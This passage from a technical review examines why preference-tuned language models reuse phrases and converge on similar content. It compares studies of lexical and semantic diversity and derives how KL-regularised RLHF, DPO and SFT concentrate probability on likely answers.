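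The n-gram score EAD also fell on all three summarisation datasets when the researchers removed the reasoning, for example from 0.78 to 0.56 on TL;DR. The summaries differed more in meaning but used less varied n-grams, so the recovery in semantic diversity does not mean the model reused fewer phrases.

### A study of style in 17 models

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that instruction tuning and RLHF do not cause the recognisable style of AI writing. The study covers 13 existing models and four small ones that Mahapatra trained. For each of 24 features of style, such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", Mahapatra divides the feature's frequency in a model's output by its frequency in a large sample of human text.

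Four base models have a tuned counterpart in the study. The table gives the average ratio over the features:

| Model | Base | Tuned | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

The p-values do not justify Mahapatra's conclusion that alignment training does not make the style worse. A p-value above 0.25 means only that the test could not distinguish the change from chance, and the average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. With only 24 features and enormous differences between them, the test could easily miss a real effect.

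The largest increase is also unreliable evidence of harm. OLMo's tuned model has a ratio of about 2,097 for headers, which alone contributes about 87 of the 104.60. Mahapatra compared OLMo with the Dolma text collection, in which headers are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the collection used for most other models. The same number of headers would give a ratio of about 2.6 against the Pile.

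None of the pairs isolates RLHF, because each compares a base model with a model after all of its post-training. Mahapatra identifies only the two Llama pairs as involving RLHF, and lists version 0.3 of the Mistral base model but version 0.2 of the tuned one, so that pair also differs in version. To show whether RLHF narrows the output further, a study would need to compare SFT models with their RLHF successors.

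The results don't contradict those of Kirk and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. A model could use bullet points at the same high rate before and after RLHF while its answers to the same prompt became much more alike.

### Which of these studies measure phrase reuse?

Only the Llama 2 experiment by Li and colleagues counted phrase reuse directly, and it compared a base model with a fully tuned one. The studies that can say something about individual stages measured related quantities:

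| Study | Models compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Base, fully tuned | Long n-grams shared across samples |
| The 2023 reply to janus | Base, SFT, RLHF | Mainly the entropy of one token |
| Kirk and colleagues | SFT, RLHF | Variety of short n-grams, meaning, logical relations |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Base, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Variety of short n-grams, meaning, logical relations |
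| Mahapatra | Base, fully tuned | Frequency of style features compared with human text |

EAD is the closest of these measures to phrase reuse, but it can't replace a count of shared phrases. In Olmo 3, EAD often rose while semantic diversity fell, so the stage that reduces semantic diversity the most may not be the one that adds the most shared wording.

Mahapatra generated 1,000 outputs per model from 15 prompts, or about 67 per prompt. These existing outputs could be used to count phrases if they are independent, but the paper reports a single random seed for all generations where the software supports one, so they may not be.

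Olmo 3 would allow a better test, because researchers could count shared 10-grams at every public checkpoint. They should choose prompts carefully, since a model may reproduce text it has memorised. Karouzos and colleagues found that runs of 13 words from the post-training data covered 7% to 30% of the test text in six of their benchmarks, but at most about 2% in the other nine.

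## Does the repetition lie in the wording or in the content?

Tuning narrows both the wording and the content of a model's answers, though not always equally, and the usual scores don't separate the two well. In the Llama 2 experiment, Li and colleagues found that tuned models repeat long phrases word for word. Karouzos and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about Olmo 3, that the collapse is "semantic, not lexical". On story prompts, EAD, which measures the variety of short n-grams, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the average embedding distance between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

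### Measuring differences in meaning

Two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a phrase. "The drug makes strokes less likely" and "People who take this medicine have fewer strokes" have no two consecutive words in common. Conversely, "The trial showed that the drug reduces the risk of a stroke" and "Nothing in the trial showed that the drug reduces the risk of a stroke" contradict each other, although they share twelve consecutive words.

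Semantic diversity, the average embedding distance between samples, can miss such a contradiction. The two sentences about the trial would probably be close together because they share a topic, so a low score doesn't prove that samples agree. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also checked whether samples imply or contradict each other. The Think model's stories still contradicted one another on balance, almost as much as the base model's.

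An average distance also hides how the samples are grouped. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. The analyst puts the cosine similarities of K samples in a K × K matrix, divides every entry by K, and finds the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which show how the samples spread over independent directions. The score is

$$\text{VS}=\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

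The Vendi score equals 1 if all K samples have the same embedding and K if they are all unrelated. If three of four samples are identical and the fourth is unrelated, the average distance is 0.5 and the Vendi score is about 1.8. If every pair instead has a similarity of 0.5, the average distance is still 0.5, but the Vendi score is about 2.9 because no sample duplicates another.

For 16 stories, the Vendi score fell from 6.9 in the Olmo 3 base model to 2.6 in the Think model. Both measures use the same embeddings, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

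### Why lexical variety may have risen in Olmo 3

EAD doesn't separate loops inside one sample from phrases shared across samples, and the two affect the score very differently. If a model writes 16 stories of 900 tokens each and all 16 contain the same 25-token sentence, that sentence has a reuse share of 100%, but its repeated copies make up only 2% of the 5-grams in the pool. If instead no two stories share a phrase, but eight of them each repeat their own 20-token sentence from token 100 to the end, the repeated copies make up 43%.

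A base model that loops could therefore score far below a tuned model that puts the same sentence in every story. Several figures from the Olmo 3 study fit this explanation:

| Task | Average length in words | EAD, base | EAD, Think | Semantic diversity, base | Semantic diversity, Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (user requests) | 872 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| PRISM (contested questions) | 723 | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
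| WritingPrompts (stories) | 704 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 158 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 137 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The lengths are averages over all 13 models. Of the 15 tasks, the four with the longest outputs are also the four on which the base model has its lowest EAD, and a repetition loop can continue for longer in a long output. On five tasks, including XSum and GSM8K, both final models had a lower EAD than the base model. The wording also became less varied on those tasks, so "semantic, not lexical" doesn't describe every task.

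Karouzos and colleagues also sampled the base model at its recommended settings, with a temperature of 1 instead of 0.6. Its EAD on stories was then 0.36 instead of 0.23, but the embedding distance hardly differed (0.59 compared with 0.54). If the lower temperature had mainly made different stories share more text, their embeddings should also have moved closer together. More repetition within each story is a likelier cause of the lower EAD. Shared phrases would also have to make up most of every story to pull EAD down to 0.23, which is unlikely given a Vendi score of 6.9.

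This is still an inference, because Karouzos and colleagues don't report how many outputs looped or how long each model's outputs were. The limit of 32,768 tokens left ample room for loops. They conclude that output length doesn't explain which models are more diverse, but their appendix on length compares tasks, not models. Scoring each sample separately for repeated n-grams would settle the question.

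Karouzos and colleagues also set V in the EAD formula to the tokenizer's vocabulary size for every n, which slightly favours long, varied texts. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a pool of 20,000 n-grams, all different, would score 1.10 before the cap at 1. This effect is too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.80.

If loops explain the low base scores, the two studies are compatible, because the tuned stories could use many different short n-grams overall and still share a few long sentences. A high EAD doesn't show whether they do. Long n-gram counts would show this, but nobody has published them for Olmo 3.

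### Similar answers from different companies' models

The best-known evidence that content narrows is *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), the paper's dataset contains 26,000 open-ended queries from real users and more than 31,000 human preference annotations. When one model answered the same query 50 times, the average cosine similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

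The researchers also pooled all 25 models' responses to a query, 1,250 in total, and selected the 50 most similar to one another. These came from about eight models. Some of the overlap was word for word, as in the iPhone case descriptions by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The researchers reported that responses to the paper's main example, a request for a metaphor involving time, formed only two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

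Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable baseline. The original researchers compared it with a median similarity of about 0.11 between responses to unrelated prompts. Almost any two relevant answers to the same question would exceed that median, because they share a topic.

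Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model sorted the responses by idea and 0.72 when embedding clustering did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so part of the effect remains against this stricter baseline.

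However, this baseline treats shared wording as normal. Two responses with the same sentence structure count as different ideas if one mentions a river and the other a thief. If models share phrases and stylistic habits on a given prompt, these raise the baseline too. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that only human responses could show by how much. They collected some for three prompts but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

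The figure of eight models also needs a reference point. The 50 most similar responses would come from about 22 of the 25 models, as in a random draw, if the models were impossible to tell apart, and from only one if each model kept entirely to its own style. Nobody has worked out what the figure would be for 25 independent and varied writers.

### Two clusters or one river?

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the metaphor test with 15 newer models and 12 topics, including time. They found more than two clusters in every topic, but the number depended heavily on the clustering algorithm. One produced between 22 and 41 clusters per topic, and another produced between 6 and 17.

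Labels for the content are easier to interpret. A language model read the 750 new responses about time and recorded what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. Schaeffer and colleagues also obtained 2,150 responses from 43 models in the original study. Of those responses, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving.

The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but the responses were still highly concentrated. Among the new responses that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86, below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give. Many of the clusters the algorithms found may just be different ways of writing about a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so it shouldn't be treated as representative of open-ended prompts.

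In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the dispute over embeddings by asking for one-word answers, in which wording and content coincide. Parikh ran each of 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", eight times on each of 105 models. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses.

In 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. This is better evidence of narrow content than a high cosine similarity, although we can infer little from single words about the variety of essays. When Parikh stopped asking for one-word answers, oak was still the first choice in 95% of replies. The content of a model's answers can therefore repeat even when the prompt allows different wording.

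A model can repeat its own answer without agreeing with other models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese in all eight runs, a less common answer than most other models gave.

### Similar meaning, different words

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured wording and meaning on the same responses. They collected at least 30 valid responses from each of 18 models to 279 prompts and scored them with 25 measures. The table gives average distances for four of these measures, and higher numbers mean greater differences. Random pairs mix models and prompts.

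| Measure | Same model | Different models | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 |
| BLEU | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.736 | 0.822 | 0.910 |
| Opening template | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 |

Like BLEU, ROUGE-L measures shared wording, but it finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. To compare the measures, Qiu and colleagues computed

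$$N=\frac{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{random}}-D_{\text{intra}}}$$

where $D_{\text{inter}}$ is the distance between different models and $D_{\text{intra}}$ the distance within one model. N is 1 if responses from different models are as close as responses from the same model, and 0 if they are as far apart as random pairs. It was 0.905 for embeddings, 0.505 for ROUGE-L and 0.341 for BLEU. Qiu and colleagues conclude that models "say similar things in different words".

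The weakness of the 0.905 is that the random pairs answer different prompts, so any measure that mainly detects the topic will give an N near 1. Compared directly, responses from different models were about 74% further apart in embedding distance than responses from the same model, which is not negligible.

The measures of wording fit the Llama 2 results well. Two responses from the same model overlap much more than two from different models. Converting the BLEU distances into similarities gives 0.163 for the same model, 0.061 for different models and 0.008 for random pairs. The contrast was sharpest in the openings. A model tended to begin its answers to a prompt in the same way each time, whereas different models' openings differed almost as much as those of random pairs. Li and colleagues also found that tuned answers overlap strongly near the beginning.

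Outputs from the same model seem to be growing more alike, and outputs from different models less alike. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from 2024 to 2026 in five model families. Of the 22 within-model distances that changed significantly, 17 fell, while 14 of the 21 between-model distances that changed significantly rose. This doesn't show that newer models reuse more long phrases, since the measures also include features such as list use and punctuation.

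### How well the scores match human judgement

Qiu and colleagues also asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form, with three ratings per pair. Embedding similarity had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. BLEU reached 0.54 and ROUGE-L 0.53, so overlap in wording predicted the ratings of meaning at least as well as embeddings did in this sample. When the same embedding model was used to match the responses sentence by sentence, the correlation rose to 0.61.

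With 90 pairs, the differences between these correlations are uncertain. Qiu and colleagues had also edited some pairs to vary their form without changing their meaning. Still, the results suggest that a single embedding per response loses some detail that people notice. In one example, two responses had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but the raters gave them 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

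Embedding distance can also reflect form rather than content. In an early trial for his census, Parikh measured how widely the embeddings of unrestricted answers were spread, and Baidu's ernie-4.5 appeared to have the most unusual content. But the distance came from its long-winded style and formatting. When Parikh asked for single words, ernie-4.5 gave no answer that another model hadn't also given.

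### Counting only good answers

A set of bad answers can be very diverse. Suppose a base model writes 16 different answers to a question, three of them good, while a tuned model repeats five different answers, all of them good. The base model gives more distinct answers, but the tuned model gives more distinct good ones, by five to three.

Shypula and colleagues (2025) measured diversity among outputs that meet a quality standard. Qiu and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a loss of raw diversity does not necessarily mean less diversity among high-quality responses. Karouzos and colleagues say the work shows that preference-tuned models keep more diversity among good outputs.

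On HumanEval, a programming test, the Olmo 3 base model had a semantic diversity of 0.411 and the final Instruct model had 0.093. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct programs, the figures were 0.123 and 0.091, so most of the difference came from programs that didn't work. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the gap barely shrank. The base and Instruct models scored 0.349 and 0.154 for all outputs, and 0.333 and 0.155 for those that followed the instructions.

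These comparisons include only prompts where a model produced at least two correct outputs, so the base model's scores may reflect an easier set of problems. They also measure differences in meaning, not wording, so a tuned model could produce more distinct good answers than its base model and still begin them all with the same sentence.

NoveltyBench (2025), a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, also tries to count differences that matter to a user, using a classifier to decide whether two outputs are distinct. Parikh reports that Zhang and colleagues found that larger models in a family are often less diverse than smaller ones.

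### What phrase reuse can stand in for

When many samples contain the same 25-token sentence, they almost certainly share its content too, although a word such as "nothing" just before it can reverse the meaning. Long shared phrases are therefore good evidence that content repeats at that point in the answer.

N-gram counts are much weaker evidence about the rest of the answer. A 10-gram makes up 2.5% of a 400-token answer, and Li and colleagues observe that tuned answers vary mostly between the long spans they share. The text between those spans could contain different arguments or the same argument in different words, and n-gram counts can't show which.

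Low phrase reuse is equally poor evidence of varied content, since a model could recommend an oak a hundred times in different words. Phrase reuse within one model also doesn't show how much different models agree, because models seem to share ideas more than wording.

Researchers could test how much of the similarity comes from shared phrases by computing the embedding distances for a base model and its tuned version, deleting the long shared phrases from the same answers, and computing the distances again. As a control, they should repeat the test with random passages of the same length deleted instead, since shortening a text can change its embedding. If the tuned answers remained much closer together than the base answers, the repetition would extend beyond the shared phrases. If most of the gap disappeared, the phrases would account for most of the similarity.

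## Why would preference tuning favour the same phrases?

The training objective of preference tuning turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability, so a phrase that scores slightly better than its alternatives can end up in most samples. When rewards are equal, phrases that were more likely before tuning stay more likely, and raters who like familiar wording may widen the gap. Li and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that shared phrases help a model plan long answers, but their tests can't distinguish planning from low entropy.

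### Confidence in the next token

A phrase recurs across samples when the model gives a high probability to each token in it. Li and colleagues measured the probability that models give to their most likely next token. The tuned Llama 2 models gave it nearly 0.9 on average on text they had generated. The base models averaged well below 0.7, both on their own text and on text written by people.

When a model reaches the start of a ten-token phrase, it completes the phrase in about 35% of samples if each token has a probability of 0.9 (0.9¹⁰), compared with about 3% if each has a probability of 0.7.

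Treating every token alike is a simplification, because real text mixes near-certain tokens with open choices. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.99 at 87% of positions and 0.3 at the rest. The average is still 0.9, but the model produces the top token at all ten positions of a near-certain run 90% of the time. If one of the ten positions is an open choice, the figure drops to 27%. This uneven distribution would explain how an average of 0.9 can occur with a reuse share of 60%, and it fits the pattern of long anchor spans with varied text between them. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, the near-certain run would appear every time.

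The tuned models seem to be more confident than the base models mainly when continuing their own text. Li and colleagues counted the tokens with a probability above 10⁻⁸ at each step. The tuned models had far fewer such tokens than the base models on their own text, but slightly more on human text. A lower temperature would have sharpened the distributions on both kinds of text.

Low variety doesn't fully explain this confidence either. The 70B base model was less confident than the tuned model even when it always chose its most likely token, which is the least random way to generate text.

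High confidence explains how a phrase can recur, but not why tuning would produce that confidence or which phrases it would favour.

### What the objective rewards

The exact solution to RLHF's KL-penalised objective, given earlier without proof, follows in a few steps. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

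The reward r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), so both terms fit into one logarithm:

$$-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, and define π*(y) as π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) divided by Z. Substituting this gives the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses in its proof:

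$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π = π*.

Z cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

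With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The units of reward are arbitrary, so only the ratio of the gap to β matters.

The same formula applies to phrases. Suppose a phrase appears in 5% of the reference model's answers and adds 0.3 to the reward of any answer that contains it, regardless of the rest. With β = 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of about 20, and it appears in 51% of the optimal model's answers. The rest of the answer can vary as much as before, so a reward model that gives slightly higher rewards to answers containing one stock sentence could produce heavy phrase reuse without making whole answers identical.

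### Why the optimum can be narrow

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (accepted at ICLR 2026), GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio to argue that the loss of variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. With a β of 0.001, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 10⁴³.

They checked the formula on a small artificial problem with two good answers. One had a reward of 0.75, and the other had a reward of 1 but was about 6.7 times less likely under the reference model. According to the formula, the two should be equally likely at β = 0.132. In the experiment, the preferred answer did change somewhere between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

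*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents the same optimum as a guarantee against mode collapse, because every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability. This is true, but an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will almost certainly not appear in a hundred samples.

If two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so the tuned model keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. An answer that was 20 times less likely than an equally rewarded one before preference tuning will still be 20 times less likely afterwards, even if β is lowered.

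Xiao, Li and colleagues studied what this means for differences of opinion among raters. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), they assume a perfect reward model in which the gap between two rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is only 0.04. The table shows how often the optimal model would then choose A over B:

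| β | Reference model chooses A 50% of the time | Reference model chooses A 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 93% |

Only the top middle cell matches the raters. With a large β, the result mostly reflects the reference model, and with a small β, the answer preferred by a bare majority of raters gets almost all the probability. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority preference practically disappears, "preference collapse". They focus on collapse that the reference model causes. If that model gives one of two answers nearly all the probability, the tuned model will too, even if the raters are evenly split.

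Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are this lopsided by drawing pairs of answers from Llama 2 7B and Meta's OPT-1.3B and comparing the probabilities within each pair. The reference models usually gave one answer close to 100% of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models' preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length cause the lopsidedness, since each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1.

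This is weak evidence that minority opinions disappear. A long answer is far less probable than a short one even if both recommend tea, and thousands of other answers may also recommend tea. How likely a model is to express an opinion or use a phrase depends on the total probability of all the answers that do so, which a comparison of two complete texts doesn't show.

### Does the type of KL divergence matter?

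Another explanation, from *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), is that the standard penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which is "mode-seeking". It averages over the tuned model's own outputs, so the model is penalised little for leaving out other answers. The forward KL divergence averages over the target distribution instead, and heavily penalises a model that misses part of it.

GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models that are too simple to match their target. A single bell curve can't match a distribution with two peaks, so it either covers one or spreads across both. If the target has two peaks, a flexible model can match both under either divergence. They also show that RLHF with a forward KL penalty leaves the ratio between equally rewarded answers unchanged, as the reverse penalty does.

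Language models can't represent every distribution exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why this matters when β is small. Suppose a base model gives valid answers 99% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal solution would remove the invalid answers and keep all the valid ones in their original proportions. If the network can't represent that distribution, the only options might be to leave the model unchanged or to make it always give one valid answer that it originally gave 1% of the time.

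A model that stays as it is earns 0.99 with no KL penalty. If it always gives the same answer, it earns 1 minus β × ln 100, or 1 − 4.6β, which is higher whenever β is below about 0.002. Below that threshold, the objective favours giving up all variety for a gain of one percentage point in validity. The direction of the KL divergence may therefore matter when the model cannot reach the ideal target, though nobody has shown how often this happens in preference tuning.

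### When raters prefer familiar text

When rewards are equal, the objective preserves the reference model's most likely phrases. It would make them even more likely if raters also gave higher scores to text that is probable under the reference model, a tendency known as typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that annotators tend to favour responses to which base models assign a higher likelihood, even when the responses are equally correct. This group proposed verbalized sampling, a prompting method for restoring variety, and is different from the group behind NoveltyBench.

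A simple model of the bias adds a bonus for likely text to an answer's true quality:

$$r(y)=r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$$

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among answers of equal quality, the optimum therefore raises the reference probabilities to a power above 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 0.1, the power is 5, and a 60/40 split between two equally good answers becomes about 88/12. With β = 0.4, the power is 2 and the split becomes about 69/31.

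These small shifts compound over a phrase. If a sentence involves three independent choices, and the reference model makes the usual choice 60% of the time at each, it makes all three usual choices in 22% of its answers. At power 5, this rises to 69%. A mild but consistent preference for the expected wording can therefore produce this bias, even without a preference for any particular sentence.

The finding supports a preference for likely text, but matching answers for correctness does not rule out other explanations. The likelier answer may also be clearer or better organised, so raters may be rewarding quality rather than familiarity. The formula also works best for comparing answers of similar length, because a text's log-probability falls with every extra token. A reward of exactly this form would therefore favour short answers, whereas RLHF models tend to write longer ones.

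If typicality bias is real, collecting more preference data won't remove it, because a reward model that perfectly predicts raters' choices will also learn their preference for conventional answers.

### How training departs from the optimum

The formula describes a perfectly trained model, but real training can stop short of the optimum or drift away from it. GX-Chen and colleagues report results of both kinds.

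In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. The optimum would preserve the ratio between the two answers' probabilities in the original model. But across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving a single answer. Most settled on 1, the likelier answer at the start, and the others apparently on 2. The optimum can't explain a collapse to 2, since it never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers.

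*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes a model towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this. Suppose a model answers 1 in 60% of samples, 2 in 30%, and gives a badly formatted answer in 10%. Both numbers earn a reward of 1 and the badly formatted answer earns 0, so the average reward is 0.9. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, the expected update to each score is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The score for 1 rises by 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 units, and the score for 2 by only 0.03. The gap between the two scores grows even though the rewards are equal, because the model samples 1 more often and so reinforces it more often.

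Once every answer has the right format, nothing except the KL penalty restores the balance. In GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the size of each update depends on

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R+\delta}$$

as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) writes it. R_i is the reward of sample i, R̄ and s_R are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If all samples earn the same reward, this is zero for each of them. With a small β, the pull back towards the original ratio is weak.

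GX-Chen and colleagues' chat experiment shows much less collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a reward model, and then scored its answers to a separate set of creative prompts:

| Model | Training reward | EAD | Semantic diversity | Mean number of distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
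| RLOO (a similar algorithm) | 15.56 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |

The answers became closer in meaning, while EAD rose, as it did on story prompts in Olmo 3. The number of distinct answers hardly changed, and the differences are smaller than the margins of error. A model at a low-β optimum would have given almost the same answer every time, so it is risky to predict the amount of phrase reuse from the formula alone.

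### The starting distribution

Training can reinforce a phrase only if the model sometimes produces it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding one 14-word string, "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Outputs containing the exact string received a reward, reduced by a length penalty, and all others received zero.

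They varied how likely the string was before reinforcement learning began. One version of each model had extra supervised fine-tuning on a set of film quotes in which the target made up 20% of the examples. Another had training that suppressed the target. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the string:

| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | With extra training, before | With extra training, after |
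|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

The suppressed versions stayed at 0%. The unmodified Qwen2-7B made no visible progress for about 40 training steps and then learned the string almost perfectly. In a batch of 64 samples, a model with a 3.52% chance of producing the string would do so at least once about 90% of the time. A model with a 0.31% chance would do so 18% of the time, so most batches would contain nothing to reinforce.

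The failures occurred because the model sampled the string too rarely to get near the optimum, not because of the objective itself. With β = 0.1 and a reward of 1, the formula would raise the string's probability from 0.31% to about 99%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 0.71%.

A more informative reward weakened this dependence on the starting point. When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for outputs close to the target, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact string in nearly 50% of samples instead of 10%. On a competition maths problem, rewarding only the final answer raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. Partial credit for correct steps raised it to 92.2%, though the suppressed version still never solved the problem.

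Preference tuning is closer to the partial-credit case because a reward model scores every answer. A rare phrase could therefore become common if the wording around it already scored well. But common phrases still have an advantage because the model samples them earlier and more often. When many phrasings would score about equally, the common one may become dominant before the model has sampled the others enough.

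Clay and colleagues also trained models on random rewards, which contain no information about quality. With only 100 maths prompts, the entropy of an OLMo model fell slightly, so its output became more concentrated even though there was no preference to learn. With 10,000 varied prompts, the entropy rose and the model lost its skills. Preference tuning usually covers a broad range of prompts, so the effect seen with 100 prompts is unlikely to be the main cause of phrase reuse in preference-tuned models.

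### Narrowing without a reward model

*Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* shows that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL divergence from the distribution of example answers, rather than maximising a reward. This strongly penalises a model for giving very low probability to any kind of answer that appears in the examples. The penalty is large if 10% of the examples open with a question but the model's answers almost never do.

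For the same reason, a model trained with SFT on a narrow set of examples copies them faithfully, which may be how the Olmo 3 Think models lost much of their variety. But SFT doesn't always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuning moved the models' diversity closer to that of the target texts, whether it started higher or lower.

SFT datasets often have just one answer per prompt, so the model has to infer from other prompts how much an answer might vary. Training on the same examples many times can push it towards the single answer given for each prompt. This would increase phrase reuse on prompts similar to those in the training data, even if the dataset as a whole is varied.

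DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, so the results about reward gaps and reference probabilities apply to it too. Its updates may narrow the output in another way. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one:

$$-\nabla L=\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

L is the loss, y_w the preferred answer, y_l the rejected one, and w a weight that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly.

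After the two answers diverge, the rejected one contains contexts that don't occur in the preferred one. At those positions, the update only lowers the probability of the rejected answer's tokens. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.6 at one such position, B 0.3 and the rejected token C 0.1. One large gradient step that lowers the log-probability of C changes these to about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03. A, which was already the most likely token, gains probability, while B loses some even though only C was rejected.

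This calculation adjusts a single distribution, whereas a real network shares its parameters across all contexts, so the effect there could be weaker or stronger. Clay and colleagues cite Ren and Sutherland (2025) as showing that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed dataset, tend to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely. This agrees with the example and suggests that DPO would reinforce any stock phrases the model acquired during SFT.

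### The planning hypothesis

All these explanations treat phrase reuse as a by-product of training. Li and colleagues suggest that it also has a use, because a model can't plan a long answer if it can't predict what it will write later. Their argument has four steps:

1. A prompt leaves most of an answer open, and a single incoherent token can throw a base model off course. The risk grows with length. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 500-token answer would escape only 61% of the time.
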